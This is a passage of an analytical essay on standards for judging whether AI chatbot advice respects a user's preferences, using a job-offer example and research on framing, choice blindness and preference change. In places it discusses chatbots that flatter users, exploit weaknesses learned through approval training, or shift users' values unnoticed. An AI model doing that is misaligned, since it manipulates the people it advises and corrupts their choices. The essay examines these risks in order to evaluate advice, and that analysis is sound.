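The woman could decide for herself which of her conversations to trust, which seems fairer, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that this decision is another choice made in another set of circumstances. Adding it to G can only leave the ranking unchanged or make it less complete. It could settle the matter only if somebody gave it priority over her other choices, and her choices alone can't justify that. Going with the majority of conversations doesn't work either, since anyone can add conversations by running another chatbot, and she may think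 most clearly in the rarest kind.

An advisor should therefore test a recommendation before making it. It could present the case for moving and ask the woman what she would choose, then present the case for staying and ask again. If her answer stays the same, the recommendation rests on more than the advisor's emphasis. If her answer changes, the advisor should tell her that it did. The test is rough because she will remember the first case while she reads the second.

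### People whose choices don't depend on the advisor

An evaluator can avoid the memory problem by comparing groups. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn about preferences when each person chooses only once. They imagine a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. 40 per cent give permission if they have to opt in, and 65 per cent leave it in place if they have to opt out.

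The same figures could describe two chatbots. Suppose that researchers randomly assign people with similar job offers to a chatbot that argues for staying or one that argues for moving, and that 40 per cent of the first group and 65 per cent of the second group move. Suppose also that nobody does the opposite of what a chatbot recommends because it recommended it. The 40 per cent who moved despite the argument for staying would presumably have moved in either group. Likewise, the 35 per cent who stayed despite the argument for moving would have stayed in either group. So 75 per cent of people make the same choice whichever chatbot they get, and the share of them who prefer moving is

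0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53.

The other 25 per cent do whatever their chatbot recommends. Of every 65 people who moved after the chatbot recommended it, 40 would have moved anyway and 25 would have stayed if the other chatbot had advised them. Evaluators couldn't get this breakdown from a satisfaction survey, because all 65 might report that the advice suited them.

The method can't show which group the woman is in if she follows the advice, because only people who go against their chatbot reveal a preference individually. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks the 25 per cent have no meaningful preference (a view for which they cite Fischhoff) can stop the analysis there. If these people do have preferences, the share of the whole population that prefers moving could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that people who follow the frame want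 the same things as similar people who don't.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to pension enrolment. They found that a sizeable majority of the employees whose choice did not depend on the default preferred to enrol, and concluded that, under plausible assumptions, most employees overall did too. Those likely to leave the firm within two years were more inclined to stay out. These findings are more helpful to an employer who has to set one default for everybody than to an advisor with a single user. That user may object, as critics of patient preference predictors did, that her decision should not depend on what similar people want.

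The calculation also needs assumptions that may not hold for chatbots. Some people react against an argument, as participants in Wise and colleagues' study did, and allowing for people who defy the advice widens the range from 40 to 65 per cent to between 5 and 100 per cent, which is almost no information. The method also assumes that a choice is correct if it stays the same. The three chatbots in Rahman's experiment all moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, so an evaluator who compared only those three could mistake their shared influence for what users already wanted. Adding a group that decides without a chatbot would help to reveal that influence.

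### Judging the options she has

Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from the evidence that preferences depend on context. The opportunity criterion, which he set out in 2004, respects people's choices without referring to any preferences behind them, consistent or otherwise. The basic idea is that it is good for people to be able to get whatever they may turn out to want. If O and O′ are two sets of options, and O′ contains everything in O and something more,

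O ⊂ O′,

then a person has more opportunity with O′, whatever she goes on to choose.

Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, says Sugden's larger aim is to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the moral basis of economics. Contractarians look for arrangements that each person could agree to, while utilitarians look for those that would produce the most welfare. Infante and colleagues explain that this changes whom economists are advising. Economists often write as if for a planner who wants to do what is best for everyone, but they could instead write for citizens, who employ public officials as their agents. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want their agents to respect those choices.

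On this view, a chatbot is the woman's agent. It should tell her what she can do, including asking for days at home or for another month to decide. It should not make any option harder to find or take up than necessary. It can recommend one if she asks, and it should help with whichever she picks. Sugden rejects Sunstein's suggestion that a satnav is paternalistic because it knows the route better than the driver. He says that if all expertise people voluntarily hire were paternalistic, the word would no longer be useful.

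This would be the easiest of the proposals to put into practice. An evaluator would list the options open to the woman and check which ones she knew about and could still take after the conversation. The evaluator would not need to know her values, or even whether she had any that were relevant to the decision. A chatbot that presented the offer as "accept or decline" would do badly, because she might never think of negotiating.

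But the criterion can't show whether she should take the job, because she can move or stay both before and after the chatbot makes a recommendation. It also can't compare two sets of options when neither contains the other. Moving would open up senior posts that she can't reach from her present job but end her Sunday lunches with her parents, and counting the options won't show which set is larger in a sense that matters.

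Some people also want fewer options. Sugden himself mentions a British betting firm with a "panic button" that lets gamblers lock themselves out for a fixed period. The firm had 2.7 million online users, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week. The button is an extra option, but its purpose is to remove others. Long lists can also make it harder to choose. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour and buys nothing when there are thirty. A chatbot that answered the woman with thirty possible careers would score well on opportunity but might leave her unable to choose. One that listed every option fairly and then flattered her into accepting the job would score just as well, because she could still have stayed.

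## Can a standard judge how a preference was formed?

Suppose one chatbot flatters the woman into wanting the job, while another helps her compare the two lives and she also ends up wanting it. Both conversations leave her with the same preference and the same freedom to stay, so distinguishing them takes a process standard, which applies to how she came to want the job, rather than a check on her preferences or options. A process standard can also apply to someone who had no ranking before she asked for advice. But it is hard to say what a good process is, and to find out whether a particular conversation followed one.

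### Building a preference with someone

To put a money value on something nobody sells, such as a clean lake, economists often use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for it. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that this asks too much of people. Someone can care a great deal about a lake without ever having thought about it in dollars.

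They describe an earlier experiment in which people compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The standard loss was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, and people answered with a multiple of it. The two groups gave almost the same multiples. A death caused by alcohol averaged 0.91 times the standard loss in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, which implies a cost of

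0.91 × $1,000,000 = $910,000 or 0.89 × $10,000 = $8,900.

People largely agreed on which deaths were worse (the correlation between the groups was 0.94), but they seem to have had no dollar figure in mind.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that researchers who ask for such figures should work as architects, not archaeologists, because there is nothing buried to dig up. They set out five requirements for doing this well:

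- Cover every dimension of value that matters to the people affected, and ask those people what the dimensions are.
- Give people few reasons to refuse to answer. In one study, 35 per cent either wouldn't say what they would pay for cleaner air or said nothing at all, although they valued it highly on other scales.
- Leave out considerations that are irrelevant to the purpose.
- Separate facts from values, so that experts estimate how many fish will die and the public decides how much that matters.
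- Ask the question on which the decision depends. If the law makes a factory pay for polluting a lake, it is a mistake to ask residents what they would pay.

Their procedure has four steps. Analysts first meet small groups with different interests, such as environmentalists and local businesses, and list what each group values about the lake. The groups then rate possible outcomes and weigh them against one another. The analysts add up the results, then vary the ratings and weights to see how much the total changes.

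Along the way, they check people's answers against each other. A chatbot could do the same with the woman. If she says that closeness to her family matters twice as much as pay, and pay four times as much as housing, then closeness should matter eight times as much as housing. If she instead says three times, she needs to revise at least one of her answers. This check catches careless answers, but it can miss discrepancies like the one in the experiment on causes of death, where both groups gave orderly multiples but the implied dollar values differed by a factor of about 100.

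Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, wanted to turn advice of this kind into a "building code". They describe the faults that can occur as people construct a preference and offer guidelines for reducing them. One fault is taking too narrow a view of the problem, as when people value one environmental programme without considering the others that need money.

Telling people about the other programmes may not be enough to solve this problem. John Payne, David Schkade and colleagues asked people to value five programmes, including preventing oil spills and returning red wolves to the Great Smoky Mountains. They described all five at the start, but people still offered much more for whichever programme they valued first. People also offered more for the remaining programmes if they had started with oil spills than if they had started with wolves. The researchers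 concluded that people may have to actually value one thing before they take it into account when valuing another. If the same is true of advice, a chatbot that lists "friends" as a consideration may accomplish less than one that asks the woman to imagine an ordinary month without them.

Some evidence suggests that training helps. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people first practise judgement tasks using assigned values, then apply the method to a familiar decision, and finally to the one they need to make. When two managers of oyster habitats tried it, the weights they gave to different considerations appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to let the most important consideration settle a choice. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had found this effect in choices between road-safety programmes.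 A trial with two people shows little more than that the procedure is feasible.

### Honest, complete and still not neutral

A rule against deception is the least controversial part of a process standard. If the chatbot gives the woman made-up low rents, her preference for moving is based on false information, and an evaluator can see this without knowing what she values.

Exploiting a weakness is harder to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. A chatbot that learned that the woman agrees to things when she is lonely, and pressed its case late at night, would fit this description. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez note in *Autonomy by Design* (2025) that some accounts of manipulation stress the manipulator's intentions, while others stress carelessness. Carelessness seems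 the more useful idea for chatbots, because it is unclear what a chatbot intends, and a system trained to win approval might learn to exploit a weakness without anyone planning it.

The next rule requires an advisor to raise all the important considerations. It would rule out a chatbot that never mentions the woman's parents, and perhaps one that spends four paragraphs on promotion and one line on her friends. But it can't guarantee neutrality. Rahman's chatbots named no values and recommended nothing, and people's priorities still shifted towards personal concerns. An evaluator who confirms that a conversation was accurate and covered both sides therefore can't infer that it left the woman's priorities unchanged.

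Another possible rule is that the woman should do her own deliberating. This would exclude a preference that she copied from the chatbot. However, people also construct preferences by deliberating, as Simon and colleagues found with students choosing between jobs. Careful thought may therefore not uncover what she wanted all along, and it doesn't guarantee that she will be happy with the result. *Getting to grips with the process of decision-making in long-term care* describes Annie, an 83-year-old who made a deliberate decision to move into a care home that her friends had recommended. Its old-fashioned look and its atmosphere soon irritated her, and it seemed to her like a prison. A deliberation rule can reasonably require that the woman weigh the reasons on both sides herself before she hears a recommendation.

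Under an endorsement standard, a preference counts as a user's own if she stands by it on reflection. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin made this kind of endorsement central to what makes a motive a person's own. The standard would exclude a craving she wishes she didn't have. But she reflects with the priorities she has at the time, and if her conversation with the AI changed those priorities, they will tend to favour the preference it produced. Her endorsement is also weaker evidence because people don't reliably notice when they are defending something they never chose.

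### Defending a choice one never made

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

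People noticed the swap at the time on only 13 per cent of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. The rest explained why they had picked a face that they had turned down. Some of their explanations can't have been the original reason, because they mentioned features that only the substituted face had. On measures such as certainty and detail, the explanations were much like the ones people gave for their real choices. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

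Few people have much at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces, so the researchers then tested opinions. In a 2012 study, they asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed position, and many argued for it coherently.

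False feedback about a choice can change later preferences. When Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and let people choose again from the same pairs, those who had missed a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in 2018. They altered some of the answers 140 people had given on political issues, then showed people the altered versions. People corrected only about half of the changes. Their opinions moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had also given reasons for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

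This is a serious problem for an endorsement test. These people were sincere and had reasons, and some kept the new opinion for at least a week. If an evaluator had asked whether they stood by it, many would have said yes, even though the opinion began as someone else's trick.

Participants caught about half of the altered political answers, so the experiments do not show that people will endorse anything. Nobody is likely to persuade the woman that she accepted a job she turned down, but a subtler error is more likely to go unnoticed. Chatbots often summarise what a user has told them, and one might write that she had put career growth first when she had said only that it mattered. She could accept the summary, explain why career growth comes first, and believe it more firmly afterwards. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not involve chatbots. They all depended on deceiving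 people, so a rule against deception would have excluded every preference they produced. Endorsement is weak evidence by itself, but it may be useful once other rules have excluded false information.

### Would she object if she knew how it happened?

The philosopher John Christman looks at how a person acquired a desire. In his 1991 account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. He also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after considering how she came to have it.

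This is a different question from whether she still wants the job. She might want it but be annoyed to learn that the chatbot had barely mentioned her friends. Or she might decide that promotion deserved the space the chatbot gave it.

Philosophers usually apply such accounts to influences like upbringing, whose details nobody can fully recover. A conversation with a chatbot is unusually easy to review because it leaves a transcript. The woman would also need a record of what she said mattered to her before the conversation, since choice blindness suggests that she can't rely on her memory. Her review would still be imperfect, because she would read the transcript with the priorities she has now, and it wouldn't show how a different conversation might have gone.

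Buijsman and colleagues begin with a weaker condition. They distinguish between a person's competence to make decisions and the authenticity of the values behind those decisions. They argue that authenticity requires at least that she be able to notice when her values change. Otherwise, she can't judge whether the change fits her "practical identity", by which they mean her most central commitments.

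They fear that people often miss such changes. In a study they cite, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. People's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, compared with 30 per cent when the two conflicted. If the same is true of advice, people are least likely to notice an advisor's influence when it strengthens a leaning they already have. Strengthening that leaning may be enough to settle a close decision.

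Buijsman and colleagues worry most about small changes that accumulate over many conversations. The evidence for this is thinner. They cite an experiment in which people who had used a biased AI system to classify medical images kept making its errors after they stopped using it. But the experiment tested them on only one further task, and misreading an image is not the same as acquiring a new value. The condition Buijsman and colleagues propose is also easy to meet as worded, because it requires only that a person could in principle notice the change. Most of the people who accepted the wrong photograph could have noticed the swap if they had looked more closely. A stricter condition would require that people actually notice the change.

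Their main remedy is "positive friction", meaning features that slow an interaction down to make people reflect. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well it works. The political experiment by Strandberg and colleagues suggests that timing could matter. Asking the woman for her reasons before she gets advice would give her a record to compare with her later views. Asking her afterwards to justify a view she took from the chatbot might strengthen that view, as giving reasons did in the experiment.

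They also want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. This would reduce one kind of pressure, but a system can adapt to the woman's values only if it knows what they are, and a process standard was supposed to avoid the need to know that.

### Two sets of rules for AI advisors

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI system may influence people's preferences. They call these "meta-preferences" and express most of them mathematically, so that a system could pursue a user's wellbeing only within those limits.

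| Criterion | What it requires | With the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set a person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values against each other | Point out if a job she wants for her family's sake would keep her from her family |
| Reflective endorsement | The person should approve at the end of how things went | Ask her later whether she would have wanted different advice |
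| Bounded influence | Don't change preferences too much or too fast, compared with a baseline | Limit how far the conversation shifts her priorities |
| Epistemic integrity | Don't make a person's factual errors worse | Get the rents and the contract right |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep options open when it is unclear what the person wants | Suggest asking for another month to decide |

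Several of these criteria catch problems that others miss. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system turns a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. This could satisfy reflective endorsement, because the new Bob is delighted, but it would violate epistemic integrity and probably bounded influence. Inner coherence also needs the other criteria, since a chatbot could reduce the conflict between the woman's career and her family by persuading her to care less about her family.

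Bounded influence is the most original of the five. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the advisor and those she would be expected to have under a baseline, such as no advice or a human advisor. The rule sets one limit, δ, on each step and another, B, on the total:

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B.

In the earlier example with two considerations, moving beats staying when the woman's weight on advancement is above about 0.43. Suppose she would have reached a weight of 0.42 on her own and reaches 0.45 with the chatbot. A limit of 0.05 permits this shift, even though it reverses her decision. Another user might go from 0.70 to 0.60, which exceeds the limit but leaves the decision the same, because moving wins at both weights. The limit therefore guards against large changes in a person's weights but offers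 little protection in a close decision. To protect the decision itself, an advisor would have to consider how close the user was to the threshold.

Kanwal and Tran accept that the absence of intervention can be the wrong baseline when a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. In such a case, respecting her agency may require more influence.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note that describes its conclusions as very tentative, takes a more practical approach and drafts instructions that a developer could give to a model. The model should look for alternatives when a user sees only two. It should ask whether the user needs to make an important decision quickly or alone, and describe possible biases as ones anybody in the user's position might have. If it raises something the user didn't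 ask about, it should say so openly, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". It may disagree, but should then normally help with whatever the user decides.

The note compares the advice its author hoped for in four imaginary situations with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as the user had put it. The author would have liked them to challenge the question more often, at least when a lot was at stake.

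In one of the situations, which resembles the woman's, a product manager feels an "itch" to do something else and asks for options. In the ideal conversation, the chatbot offers four possible causes of the itch, including a wish for more meaningful work. The manager replies that the daily work is monotonous and that they want something more meaningful. The chatbot has been open and hasn't pushed, but if a real user gave this reply, it would be hard to know whether they had wanted meaningful work all along or got the idea from the chatbot's list.

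Forethought also suggests a rule of thumb for challenging how a user sees a decision, which is to ask whether the user would thank the advisor for it, now or in hindsight. This test relies on the user's endorsement, so choice blindness is a reason not to let it override the rules about honesty and openness.

### Which of these rules could an evaluator check?

An evaluator could check some of these rules from a transcript, but would need an experiment for others.

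| Rule | What an evaluator could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Claims about rents, contracts and the employer | Predictions about how she would like her new life |
| Cover the important considerations | Whether the chatbot raised what she had listed beforehand, and options such as remote work | What else is important, and how much space each point deserves |
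| Don't exploit weaknesses | Whether the chatbot pushes harder when test users seem tired or lonely | Whether a vivid appeal counts as exploitation |
| Leave the deliberating to her | Whether she gave her own reasons before it recommended anything | Whether those reasons affected her choice |
| Limit influence | Average priorities of people randomly assigned to a chatbot or to a baseline | The effect on any one person |
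| Secure her endorsement | Her answer, now and later | Whether she would have endorsed the opposite advice too |
| Leave an acceptable history | Whether she objects after seeing the transcript and her earlier answers | Whether the conversation also shaped that reaction |

Truthfulness is the easiest to measure. For beliefs that take the form of forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest scoring rules such as the Brier score. If p is the probability that somebody gives to an event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

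(p − o)².

Lower scores are better. If the woman thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the employer will let her work from home, and it does, her score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the chatbot had read the contract and raised her estimate to 90 per cent, her score would have been 0.01. A single good score could be luck, but if scores got worse on average across many users, the chatbot would be misleading people.

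Influence on priorities can also be measured, as Rahman's experiment showed, but only for groups. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares a person as she is with how she would have been under the baseline, and nobody can observe both. Group averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. A chatbot that made career-minded users more career-minded and family-minded users more family-minded might leave the average unchanged. An evaluator should therefore also check whether people's priorities spread further apart.

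### Who chooses the process?

Each of these rules requires someone to make a value judgement. Gregory and colleagues would leave out irrelevant considerations, and they give blame as an example. They suspect that people would want more money for a damaged habitat if a hated chemical company had spilled something there than if the cause were natural, but under the American law on such damage, blame was irrelevant to the valuation. No law covers whether the woman's wish to impress her old classmates should count towards her decision. Whether the chatbot includes that wish or leaves it out, it makes a judgement about which of her motives deserve respect.

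The purpose of the exercise also matters. Gregory and colleagues say that a survey meant to predict a public vote should include whatever will sway the voters, even if a survey meant to value damage should leave it out. Payne and colleagues likewise say that their building code must depend on whether the aim is to predict or to design. Kanwal and Tran write that their five criteria are "not uniquely correct" and leave others to set the tolerances and the baseline.

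This looks like the start of a regress. People need values to choose a good process, but they may have constructed those values too, and would then need a good process for constructing them, and so on. If the regress can't be stopped, a process standard only moves the original problem back a step.

One reply is that people can agree on a process while disagreeing about the result. The woman's mother wants her to stay and her former boss thinks she should go, but both can accept that the chatbot shouldn't lie about rents, hide the option of remote work or rush her. Similarly, people accept rules for a fair trial without agreeing on who is guilty. Such shared rules exclude the worst conversations, but they don't determine how much the chatbot should write about her friends.

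The woman could also choose the rules herself before the conversation starts. She might ask the chatbot to argue both sides, to hear her reasons before giving a recommendation, and to keep a record of her answers. She might construct her preference for these rules on the spot too, and the chatbot's default settings would probably influence it. But she doesn't yet know which option the rules will favour, so she is less likely to pick them to reach a particular answer.

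When several processes seem acceptable, the advisor can use the earlier test of presenting the case for each option in turn and seeing whether the user's answer changes. The test doesn't remove the value judgement, but it shows whether that judgement affects the decision.

The last reply is that, in practice, some choice is unavoidable. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker conceded that their correction of patients' survey answers relies on the controversial assumption that true preferences exist, but called the correction "the best that we can think of" when somebody has to decide with imperfect data. A chatbot is in much the same position. If it answers the woman at all, it has to put something first and choose some words over others. Developers who decline on principle to choose a process will still end up with one, perhaps whichever earned the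 most approval in training. This is a strong argument for choosing the process deliberately, but it doesn't help developers decide which one to use.

Even with agreed rules, equally fair conversations with two chatbots might lead the woman to different choices, one to move and the other to stay. Under a process standard, she could rely on either chatbot, but not on the one that flattered her into the job, however pleased she was with its advice.

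## Can advice be judged by what the person values afterwards?

If two fair conversations would lead the woman with the job offer to different choices, one way to compare the conversations is to see how things turn out. If she moves and is glad of it a year later, perhaps the advice was good. This test doesn't require her to have ranked her options when the offer arrived, and people often judge their friends' advice this way. Researchers could ask whether she is satisfied, whether she regrets the decision, how well she is doing, or whether the person she has become approves of it.

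But her answers will depend partly on what she chose. After a year, she knows only the life she chose. She has made friends there, got used to the drawbacks, and probably wants to think she chose well. If she would have been equally glad after a year of staying, her approval doesn't show that moving was better.

### Liking what one has chosen

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this problem since 1956, when Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment. In the usual design, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. Researchers add up two changes:

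spread = rise of the chosen item + fall of the rejected item.

The spread was positive in many studies. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. Somebody who has turned down an attractive item can reduce this discomfort by deciding that the item wasn't so attractive.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the spread would be positive even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings measure preferences imperfectly, and a choice gives further evidence of what a person already liked. Someone who ranks one print slightly above another and then chooses the lower-ranked one probably never liked the first much more. Her next ranking is therefore likely to move towards her choice, even if choosing had no effect on her.

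Their clearest example is an experiment with four-year-olds by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. Children chose between two items they had rated equally, A and B. Those who chose A then had to choose between B and a third item, C, which they had also rated the same. If rejecting B had no effect on them, the researchers reasoned, half should now pick it. Only 37 per cent did, compared with 53 per cent of children who had received A without choosing it. But suppose the children had slight preferences that the ratings missed. A child who picks A over B probably has one of these three rankings:

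A ≻ B ≻ C, A ≻ C ≻ B, or C ≻ A ≻ B.

B beats C in only one of them, so about a third of the children should pick B even if their preferences never change.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some chose after the first ranking, as in the usual design, and others chose after both. The second group's rankings also moved in favour of the print they later chose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the theorem behind the objection is incorrect as stated and holds only in part. The experiment doesn't depend on the theorem, though, and it shows that choosing didn't cause some of the spread between chosen and rejected options in the older studies.

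*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) tested whether any of the effect was real by combining 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in all. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that publication bias explained it.

Some researchers avoid the problem by making the choice arbitrary, so that it can't reveal an existing taste. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see, but the options were actually dummies. They later gave higher ratings to whatever they had supposedly chosen, but only if they thought they had made the choice themselves, rather than a computer. If the same is true of advice, a chatbot that helps the woman feel she made the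 decision herself may also make her more satisfied with it, whatever she decided.

The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, object that these experiments mostly use hypothetical choices between vaguely described options, and often deceive participants. In their test, people chose between lotteries for real money. The researchers randomly paired each target lottery with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so that whether people chose the target depended almost entirely on the pairing rather than on their tastes. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery. Those who had chosen the target before picked it about as often as those who had rejected it.

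The two sets of results are compatible. Alós-Ferrer and Granic deliberately made the first choice easy and described the options exactly, whereas the woman with the job offer faces a painful trade-off between two lives she can describe only roughly. Her decision is more like choosing a holiday. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports a study in which people rated destinations more highly after choosing them, and still did so three years later, but did not do this for destinations a computer had picked. That comparison doesn't by itself answer Chen and Risen, because a person's own choice, unlike a computer's, reveals something about her tastes.

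Even a small effect could make later approval useless in a close decision. With equal weights on advancement and closeness to her family, moving scored 5.5 points in the earlier example and staying 5.0. Suppose that choosing an option raises its score by 0.3 and lowers the other's by 0.3 (the figures are invented). Moving would then lead by 5.8 to 4.7 if she moved, and staying would lead by 5.3 to 5.2 if she stayed. She would approve of either choice afterwards, even though she originally ranked staying second. The smaller firm, at 2.5 points, would still score below both, so checking for later approval can still identify clearly bad advice.

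### A trial that measured well-being

A person's well-being is probably harder to change than her opinion of her own decision. The best evidence on how AI advice affects well-being comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time. The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific suggestions, and whether they included personal information about the user. A control group talked to the same model about hobbies or interests. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

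By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, where the advice was mostly about hobbies. Personal information raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people were at first less inclined to follow a personalised chatbot, but that study measured willingness, whereas Luettgau and colleagues measured what people said they had done. People seemed to follow advice with serious consequences about as readily as trivial advice. More than 60 per cent followed the advice even when a language model rated the stakes as high or very high.

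The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression, sleep, work and social life into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed a hobby. At the follow-up, the difference was only 0.02 points (interval −0.07 to 0.04). In every group, about 6 to 8 per cent of people developed noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression, so the advice doesn't seem to have harmed a subgroup in a way that can't be seen in the averages.

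People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, and their ratings were about a point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. Both differences were nearly as large or larger among people who had only received advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion helps people, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Either way, a developer who surveyed only the people who had followed the advice would have concluded that discussing their problems with the chatbot had helped.

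Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it doesn't show that chatbots do nothing for well-being. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that whether they help or harm depends on what people would have done otherwise. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that short conversations with a chatbot improved people's well-being compared with writing in a journal. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that Flourish, an app designed to support well-being, improved students' emotional well-being, mainly by increasing positive feelings. Luettgau and colleagues tested one conversation with a general-purpose model that has since been overtaken, and they screened out potentially harmful replies. They also relied on people to report whether they had followed the advice. Two or three weeks is hardly long enough to find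 out whether a decision such as moving to another city was right, though it is long enough to try a new bedtime.

This kind of trial can still give a reason to prefer one advisor when the value-consistency standard can't. In the earlier example, where researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for opposite choices, both groups may say that the advice fitted their values. If one group is sleeping badly and more depressed a year later, that is a reason to prefer the other group's chatbot, and the researchers don't need to know what the participants valued or whether they had ranked their options beforehand.

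The result would still be an average, and the woman may differ from the people who did better. She could also reasonably accept a lower score for the sake of something she cares about more, such as looking after a sick parent or doing hard work she thinks is important. Somebody must also decide which questionnaires to use as measures of well-being and when to send them. An advisor that recommended whatever scored best would be applying its designers' theory of a good life.

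### When the choice changes the chooser

Some decisions change people's values so much that it is unclear whose later approval should count. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) examines how far AI can help with such decisions. He assumes an ideal, unbiased system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so a better model would not remove the limits he finds.

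In what Villiger calls an easy choice, a person can in principle work out the expected value of each option by multiplying the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adding up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

AI can help by finding options she has missed, improving her probability estimates and asking questions that help her decide how much an outcome matters to her. "Easy" here means only that her values determine an answer, though calculating it may still take a lot of work.

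The philosopher L. A. Paul describes transformative choices, in which a person can't assign a value to every possible outcome beforehand. Her best-known example is having a child. People learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, and becoming one may change what they care about. Someone who loved going out may come to prefer evenings at home. Paul concludes that a prospective parent can't use standard decision theory to determine whether having a child is rational.

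Asking people who have already made the choice seems an obvious remedy, and an AI system could collect thousands of their reports. Villiger replies that one person's utilities don't transfer directly to another, because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. To convert another person's value into the woman's, an advisor would need to know a and b in

her value = a × the other person's value + b.

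It could work these out if it knew how two outcomes compared on both scales, but according to Villiger, such fixed points don't seem to exist. Ratings in words, such as "liked" or "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but people may mean different things by the same words.

Training the system on her own messages doesn't solve the problem either. It could predict how she would value parenthood from how similar people valued it, but those would be their values. Or it could use her own past choices, but none of them concerned parenthood. Even if it could predict perfectly how her values would change, she would still have to decide how to weigh her present values against her future ones. Villiger thinks that question is normative, so no prediction can answer it.

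Predictions can inform the choice, though he is right that they don't settle it. If nine in ten people much like the woman were miserable after such a move, she would have a good reason to hesitate, even though the experience was theirs and not hers. Moving would also be less transformative than having a child, particularly if she has lived away from home before.

Ruth Chang studies choices that remain hard even when people know what the options are like. Villiger's example is someone choosing between becoming a doctor, to help others, and becoming a philosopher, to pursue the truth. Neither career may be better, yet they are too different to count as equally good, so tossing a coin seems the wrong way to decide. Chang calls such options "on a par". A person can drift into one of them or commit to it by putting her will behind one of its attractions. On Chang's view, committing gives her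 a new reason to choose that option.

If the woman's two lives are on a par and she commits to the new job, her approval a year later partly reflects the commitment. She might have approved of staying just as sincerely if she had committed to that instead. Villiger notes that somebody who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had always preferred it. An advisor that learns from the woman's behaviour could therefore mistake her commitment for a long-standing preference and present the new job to her as the right answer.

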